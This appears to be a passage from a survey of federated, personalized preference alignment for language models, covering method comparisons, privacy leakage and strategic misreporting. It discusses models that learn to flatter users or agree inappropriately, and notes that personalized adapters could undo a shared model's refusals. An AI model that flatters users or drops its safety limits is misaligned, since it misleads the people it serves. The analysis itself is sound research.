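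The mixture prior reduces the penalty on codes for staying apart, but it does not push them apart. If they have all collapsed to the same distribution, the mixture is also that distribution, and staying there has no penalty. The second remedy therefore adds two prototype codes that start at right angles. The server sorts clients into two equal clusters by their mean codes and assigns a prototype to each cluster. The loss then pulls each client's code towards its prototype and penalises prototypes that are no longer at right angles. This would separate clients into two groups even if they all had the same preferences, so well-separated codes are not in themselves evidence that clients' preferences differ.

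The experiments used the split of HH-RLHF into helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients, who conflict mainly on harmful requests. A GPT-4 model compared each policy's answers with those of the untuned model. Each cell gives the win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Base model | Method | 10 clients (%) | 50 clients (%) | 100 clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | FedDPO | 48.1 / 77.3 | 43.1 / 69.2 | 41.5 / 67.2 |
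| | FedBiscuit | 48.9 / 75.1 | 44.2 / 71.5 | 42.3 / 69.4 |
| | FedVPL | 62.2 / 84.6 | 54.2 / 78.1 | 53.1 / 77.3 |
| | FedVPA-GP | 66.5 / 89.2 | 58.3 / 84.1 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | FedDPO | 52.3 / 83.1 | 44.2 / 78.5 | 41.2 / 75.3 |
| | FedBiscuit | 51.7 / 82.5 | 46.2 / 78.1 | 43.4 / 76.1 |
| | FedVPL | 66.8 / 89.2 | 56.4 / 84.3 | 53.3 / 80.4 |
| | FedVPA-GP | 73.2 / 96.3 | 64.5 / 95.1 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

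FedVPA-GP did best in every comparison, although its scores also fell as the same data was spread over more clients. Each client also took part in fewer rounds, about 25 when there were 10 clients and about 5 when there were 100.

FedVPL already had more than half of FedVPA-GP's helpfulness lead over FedBiscuit. If FedVPL's codes had collapsed, it would effectively be a single shared model, and this result would be odd. Either its codes kept some information, or part of the lead comes from something other than personalization.

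Koo and colleagues tested FedVPA-GP on new clients by training on ten clients and inferring codes for ten others without updating the model. Its win rates for the new clients were 63.2% and 91.2%, only 2 to 3 points lower than for the original ones, while FedVPL's dropped by 7 to 9 points. FedVPA-GP's harmlessness win rate was 89.2% when the clients were evenly split and only fell to 87.2% when just two of ten held harmlessness data. The added overhead is small, at 0.9 million parameters, 256 bytes per upload for the code's means and variances, and 18% more time per round than FedDPO.

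However, the selector's formula makes it hard to see how the codes could represent opposite tastes. It adds an offset to the scores for "A" and "B" that depends on the code but not on the responses. Suppose the selector scores a brief answer 1 higher than a detailed one, and a client's code adds 3 to whichever comes first. If the brief answer is first, it leads by $1 + 3 = 4$. If the detailed answer is first, it leads by $-1 + 3 = 2$. The selector therefore picks the first answer in both cases, whichever kind it is. During training, the encoder also sees which response the client chose in the same pair that the selector has to predict, so the code may just pass that choice to the selector. The software may differ from the formula, but the method as printed does not explain its results.

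The evaluations were also small. Each used at most 30 samples, which gives a standard error of about 9 points for a win rate near 50%. For both criteria, the judge received the same instruction to pick the response that was "more helpful and harmless". A single model that answers ordinary questions well and refuses harmful ones could score well on both, so high scores do not require different models for different clients.

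### Starting models for clients with 20 examples

Phone users with about a dozen preference pairs have too little data to train an adapter from scratch. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) proposes APO (approximate Pareto optimality), which gives each new client a starting model chosen to suit its priorities. This model is an aligner, meaning that it revises another model's answer. Its prompt contains that answer and the client's weights for criteria such as helpfulness and safety, so the weights already act as a short plain-text code.

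Each client $i$ has a DPO loss $l_i^{(j)}$ for every criterion $j$ and a weight $\lambda_i^{(j)}$, and APO aims to make the products $\lambda_i^{(j)} l_i^{(j)}$ equal. A client with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety would accept a safety loss four times as high as its helpfulness loss. Training has three stages:

1. The server groups clients whose criteria have the same order when ranked by weighted loss. It then splits these groups further according to how each client's losses need to change.
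2. Each group trains a starting model with FedAvg. Every local step must avoid worsening the criterion with the highest weighted loss, but may worsen others by a limited amount.
3. The clients practise adapting this model to small samples of their data, and the server moves the model towards the adapted versions so that later clients can adapt faster.

A new client joins the group that best matches its losses and adapts that group's model to its own 20 examples.

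Yang and colleagues trained on 131 clients with Chatbot Arena data and 95 with UltraFeedback data, with 50 examples per client, and tested on new clients. A reward model scored the answers on each criterion, and the final score, from 0 to 1, combines these scores using the client's own weights. With Llama-3.2-3B, APO scored 0.83 on the Chatbot Arena data and 0.79 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.78 and 0.74 for the best competing methods. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.78 and 0.67, compared with 0.76 and 0.61.

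These scores may overstate the benefit. APO's UltraFeedback results with Llama match the figures labelled "best" in a separate test of the grouping method, where the average was 0.72 rather than 0.79. When Yang and colleagues compared APO with FedAvg at several stages of training, its lead on UltraFeedback averaged 1.8 points rather than 5. APO was still ahead in 52 of 56 comparisons, so its advantage is probably real but small.

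The theory guarantees that the starting model comes close to each client's best result only under strong assumptions, including one local step per round, but the experiments used two or three local steps.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Sent each round | Stays with the client | Number of models | Baselines | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pFedDPO | Changes to the whole base model | Adapter | One base model, one adapter per client | FedDPO, centralized DPO | Accuracy on training pairs 2 points lower than FedDPO on SHP |
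| FedPDPO | Adapter | Language head, reward head, bottleneck | One base model and adapter, one set of private parts per client | FedAvg and four personalized methods | 1.7 to 4.8 points of test accuracy over the best rival |
| FedVPA-GP | Selector, encoder and the client's code | Weights for other clients' codes | One selector, one policy | FedDPO, FedBiscuit, FedVPL | 2 to 12 points of win rate over FedVPL |
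| APO | Adapter changes | Adapted aligner | Four or eight starting models, one aligner per client | Untuned model, FedAvg and four others | 0.02 to 0.06 over the best rival, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The gains in the last column are not comparable with one another. Ranking two recorded responses more accurately may not change what the model writes, and a win rate depends on the judge and on how good the untuned model was. The base models also range from 82 million to 3 billion parameters, and none of the four methods was tested against another.

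Even comparisons within a paper can be uneven. FedVPA-GP's policy trains on the server and on its own responses, which gives it the same advantages over FedDPO that FedBis had. FedBiscuit is a fairer baseline because it shares both advantages. But FedBiscuit's policy has no information about the client, so beating it shows that the whole method works better without showing that the code is the reason.

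The main results for pFedDPO, FedPDPO and FedVPA-GP omit local training, the baseline that matters most to a client deciding whether to join. APO was compared with two methods in which clients adapt a model without help from other clients. DITTO trains only on the client's own example answers, while FSPO starts from a model trained on synthetic preferences and adapts it to the client's comparisons. APO beat both with Llama-3.2-3B, where DITTO scored 0.55 on the Chatbot Arena data and 0.47 on UltraFeedback, and FSPO scored 0.78 and 0.63. These methods differ from APO in more than the lack of collaboration, but Yang and colleagues also ran a more direct preliminary test with 15 clients. Starting local training from a jointly trained model instead of a random one raised hypervolume, a measure of how well a set of answers covers the possible trade-offs between criteria, from 0.728 to 0.820.

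No experiment used clients known to label the same pairs in opposite ways, though FedVPA-GP's clients come closest. APO's clients weighted criteria differently, but all wanted safer, more helpful answers.

### Harmful and flattering preferences

A model that closely fits its user's preferences may also fit harmful ones. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that private adapters could encode harmful or biased preferences that averaging would have moderated. They recommend monitoring or auditing the adapters, but the server cannot inspect an adapter that never leaves the device. Koo and colleagues warn of "filter bubbles" that reinforce harmful biases. APO lets clients give safety a low weight, which trains their models to tolerate a high safety loss, yet Yang and colleagues identify no ethical concerns.

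Flattery is a subtler risk because the user may enjoy it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%, and in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the two shares were nearly equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. One exception was mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by a margin of 23 points.

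People in general only mildly prefer answers that agree with them, but personalized training could turn one client's mild preference into a strong habit in the model. Because DPO exaggerates mild preferences, a client who picks the flattering answer 60% of the time could end up with a model that writes it 98% of the time. In a shared model, training data from clients who dislike flattery would counteract this.

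Personal information can have this effect without any training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the model should have corrected or qualified a claim. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement. The paper notes that personalization need not involve flattery, since a model can recognise someone's political views and still introduce other perspectives. A profile in the prompt works much like a short code, so these findings are most relevant to FedVPA-GP and to the weights in APO's prompts.

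Developers could set the limits in the shared part, for example by training the base model to refuse dangerous requests, and leave only matters like tone and length to the client. How well this works depends on what the client can change. A LoRA adapter adds directly to the shared weights, so training it can undo what the shared model has learned. Ten local steps corrected 92% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues' shared reward model had initially ranked wrongly, and the same flexibility could let a client reverse a judgment that was meant to stay the same for everyone. FedPDPO's private language head also directly controls which words the model writes. A short code cannot change any weights, so the shared policy's limits should hold better if that policy was trained to respect them for every code.

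None of the four papers tests this reply. Koo and colleagues report harmlessness win rates, but not how the model answers harmful requests when it has the code of a client who only ever rewarded helpfulness. A direct test would include some clients who reward compliance or flattery, then check their personalized models on requests that the shared model refuses and on false claims that it corrects. The claims could come from a set of 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to draw inappropriate agreement from a model.

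## What clients' preference reports reveal and whether they can be trusted

Personalized models keep some of their parts private, but in every federated design the clients still send something to the server. What they send can reveal their preferences even though the preference pairs stay where they are:

| Design | What each client sends | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | Adapter trained on its pairs | Traces of its prompts and choices |
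| FedBiscuit | Adapter, and its loss on every selector | Its preference group |
| FedGD | Adapter, and its loss on every expert | Its preference group |
| FedVPA-GP | Selector, encoder and its code | A numerical summary of its taste |
| Adaptive reward rule | A score for every sampled response | Its opinion on each question |

An adapter is the hardest of these to interpret, because it blends the effects of many pairs. Scores are the easiest.

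### Scores that disclose opinions

Suppose the policy generates a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of five questions, about taxes, rent, migration, schools and nuclear power. A phone user's private reward model scores all ten answers. On taxes, it gives the left-leaning answer 0.8 and the right-leaning one 0.3. It also scores the left-leaning answer higher on rent, migration and schools, but not on nuclear power. The user's chats and choices never leave the phone.

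One pair of answers would reveal little about a user's politics, since the left-leaning answer might be better written. But suppose the reward models of left-leaning users score the left-leaning answer higher 80% of the time, and those of right-leaning users do so 20% of the time, independently for each question. A reward model that scores the left-leaning answer higher on four out of five questions is then 64 times as likely to come from a left-leaning user as from a right-leaning one, if users are evenly split. The server can therefore be 98% sure that this user leans left.

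Scores can even reveal exact private figures. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), each country scores the policy's guesses about its survey answers. One question asks whether Germany has too much influence in the EU, too little or about the right amount, with a fourth option for no answer. Suppose a country's private predictor puts the shares at 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and the score is the cosine similarity between the guess and those shares. Four guesses that each put 100% on a different option would earn 0.857, 0.343, 0.343 and 0.171. Dividing each score by their sum gives the private shares, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Less extreme guesses would also work, because any four linearly independent ones give the server enough equations to recover the shares.

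Pew publishes these countries' answers, so the calculation reveals nothing secret here. If each client were one person's phone, the same calculation would recover the predictor's estimate of that person's opinions.

### Losses and group labels

When the server regroups clients in FedBiscuit and FedGD, it collects a few losses from each one, and these can be enough to reveal a client's preference. Suppose one selector gives detailed answers a 90% chance of being preferred over brief ones, and another gives brief answers the same chance. A client who always prefers brief answers has an average loss of 2.30 on the first selector and 0.11 on the second. The server uses this difference to assign the client to a group.

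How much this matters depends on what the group has in common. Kim and colleagues simulated groups that differed in the tone and level of difficulty they preferred, which most people would not mind revealing. But the algorithm also allows groups to form around politics or religion. A dishonest server could also send out a selector that scores only political slant and learn each client's leaning from a single loss value.

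Wu and colleagues promise robust measures in their ethics statement to stop clients from inferring anything about one another's data, but that promise does not cover the server, which receives every client's losses.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates by letting the server see only their sum. The main idea, described in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), is that each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts.

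Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 25, and B and C on 70. The first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it, so A sends 67, B sends 35 and C sends 6. Each sent number looks random on its own, but they add up to 108, which wraps around to 8, the true sum.

Real clients round their updates to integers and mask every parameter in this way. The protocol less than doubles the communication and still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway.

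*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out that FedAvg is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only two sums. One is the sum of the clients' updates, each multiplied by that client's number of examples, and the other is the total number of examples. If the model is trained on text messages, the server might learn that somebody typed a certain word, but not who typed it.

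However, this depends on the server following the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can bypass the protection by sending different models to different clients.

### Why fairness rules need more than a sum

Many of the rules meant to help minorities need information about individual clients. FedBiscuit and FedGD compare each client's losses, and FedGD also needs each client's group membership to sample the groups equally. The adaptive rule weights each client by its past scores. The minimum rule needs the lowest score, which a sum does not show.

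Splitting clients into groups also means that each client's update is combined with fewer others, which makes it easier to isolate. In FedBiscuit's summarization experiment, five clients trained three selectors in each round. In about three quarters of rounds, at least one selector would have had exactly one client, so the sum for that selector would have been that client's own update. When FedGD takes one client from each of four groups and a fifth at random, three of the groups have only one client. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes a related danger, in which dropouts leave only one client in a group and expose part of its update.

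Some of the conflict could be avoided by writing the rules differently. The alpha rule needs only the sum of $e^{\alpha r_i}$ over all clients. Each client can compute its own term, and a strongly negative $\alpha$ approximates the minimum rule. The adaptive rule could also work with sums, since each client can keep track of its own past scores. One secure sum would give the denominator of the weights, and a second would give the merged reward.

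Clustering is harder to combine with secrecy, but *EBS-CFL* (2025) presents a protocol for clustered training that keeps both a client's gradients and its cluster confidential. Sampling groups equally could also let the server eventually guess a client's group, because clients in smaller groups take part more often. With groups of 15 and 5, for example, a client in the smaller group takes part three times as often.

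*PrivFairFL* (2022) found that most methods for group fairness in federated learning sacrificed privacy, and proposed combining cryptographic computation with added noise instead.

### Leakage from the trained model

Even when the updates are hidden, the finished model may reveal whether a particular preference pair was in the training data. Testing for this is called membership inference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* on models trained centrally with DPO and PPO. They report the AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random training pair above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

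| Mistral-7B trained on | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With PPO, the recorded pairs affect the policy only through the reward model. Feng and colleagues suggest that the film reviews leaked less because a preference for positive text is easy to learn, and a large model can learn it without memorising examples. On Stack Exchange, PPO achieved a higher average reward than DPO, so its better privacy did not obviously reduce quality.

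These results are one reason to train a separate judge. But the judge is also trained on the preference pairs, and in FedBis every client that helps train the judge, called a selector, receives a copy of it. Feng and colleagues did not test how much a judge leaks about the pairs.

They call their method optimistic because it assumes access to the starting model and to the trained model's probabilities. In FedDPO, every client has both. However, a successful test on the shared model shows only that some client had the pair, not which one. Their theory also predicts more leakage from smaller training sets, which is a reason for an adapter trained on a dozen pairs to stay on the phone.

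### What differential privacy would add

In the usual federated version of differential privacy, each client clips its update to a maximum length, and the clients or the server add random noise. Adding or removing one client's data can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, someone who thought it 50% likely that a client took part could become at most 73% sure of it.

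Clients can combine the two protections by each adding a little noise before secure aggregation. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this provably prevents anyone from reconstructing an individual's data from the messages.

Privacy noise is likely to hurt clients with minority preferences most. If the server averages each preference group separately and adds the same amount of noise to each sum, the average for a group of 5 is three times as noisy as the average for a group of 15. Repeated reports also weaken each client's privacy. If a client returns scores for 100 batches, each with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the simplest accounting adds these values to get a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. At that level, a change in the client's data could change the probability of a given set of reports by a factor of up to about 22,000.

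The main texts of the papers on FedBiscuit, FedGD and the adaptive rule describe neither differential privacy nor secure aggregation. The instruction-tuning method FedHDS comes closer to such protection, since it still worked with noise added to its group centres. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method that achieves approximate group fairness with differential privacy, so privacy and fairness are sometimes compatible.

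### Reasons to exaggerate

Hiding individual reports makes dishonest ones harder to catch. As *CQSA* (2026) notes, secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. Clients who disagree also have a reason to misbehave, as this example with the average rule shows:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1's true scores | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Client 2's true scores | 0.3 | 0.7 |
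| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Client 1's exaggerated scores | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average after exaggeration | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Client 1 changes the winner from B to A by exaggerating its preference. It gains 0.2 and client 2 loses 0.4. If client 2 exaggerates too, both responses average 0.5, and the server can no longer determine which client has the stronger preference.

A minimum rule picks the response whose lowest score is highest. It gives clients a different reason to lie, because a client can block a response by exaggerating how poorly it serves them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which client 1 values response A at 0.5 and response B at 0.75, while client 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The rule picks A, whose lowest score is 0.5. If client 1 falsely reports a value of 0 for A, A's lowest score drops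 to 0 and B, which client 1 prefers, wins.

If scores run from 0 to 1, one client among 1,000 can move the result by at most 0.001 under the average rule, but can move it much further under a minimum rule, however many other clients there are. Park and colleagues give the example of a person who favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, while everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. Taking the minimum score for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the first answer 33%. If that person reports 87% instead of 60%, the first answer gets 60%, the share they wanted.

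Clients can also mislead the server without altering their scores. FedAvg weights each client by its number of examples, which the server cannot count. In the earlier example with two hospitals, the hospital with 100 conversations could raise its weight from 25% to 75% by claiming to have 900. In FedBiscuit, members of a minority could misreport their losses to spread themselves over two of the three clusters and win the majority vote.

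Personalization should weaken these incentives. If a client's own code or adapter largely determines the answers it gets, a false report mostly harms that client's model.

### What truthful reporting costs

A method is strategyproof if no client can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ clients, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value.

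The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. A voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes and never rewards a false vote must always choose the same voter's favourite outcome. If that voter's favourite response is worthless to everyone else, while the others share a favourite that the voter likes almost as much, the rule yields a total value of 1 when nearly $k$ was possible.

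Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by assuming that the policy can adjust every feature of its responses independently, for example making them shorter without making them less polite. Their method estimates how much each client values each feature and takes the median across clients. If three clients value politeness at 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays 2 even if the third client claims 900, while the average would jump from 4 to 301. The method then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic median consistent with the data.

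Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but its upper limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per client. With $d$ features, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy, the loss in average value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The second term grows with the number of clients. If that number doubles, each client must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. The guarantee is therefore of little use for thousands of phone users with a dozen comparisons each.

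The first term is doubtful because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more clients join, which need not happen when clients' values are skewed. For the college-admissions chatbot, mentioning the Pell Grant raises the average value but makes the median user worse off, so a median rule would leave the grant out however many students joined. The median rule therefore resists exaggeration, but it also discounts minorities who really do care more.

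Payments can make honesty worthwhile without this loss. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each client for the harm its report does to the others. In the example with the average rule, client 1's exaggeration made client 2 worse off by 0.4, so client 1 would pay 0.4 for a gain of 0.2. Park and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is always a client's best choice under this mechanism, and that the result still maximises total welfare. The proof assumes that clients weigh the charge against how close the result is to their true opinion.

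*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule that gives honest workers more influence or payment over time.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that a large AI company could build them into what it pays people for feedback. A group of hospitals might agree to something similar, but phone users are unlikely to pay to rate answers. The server would also need each client's individual report to check the charge, but secure aggregation is designed to hide those reports.
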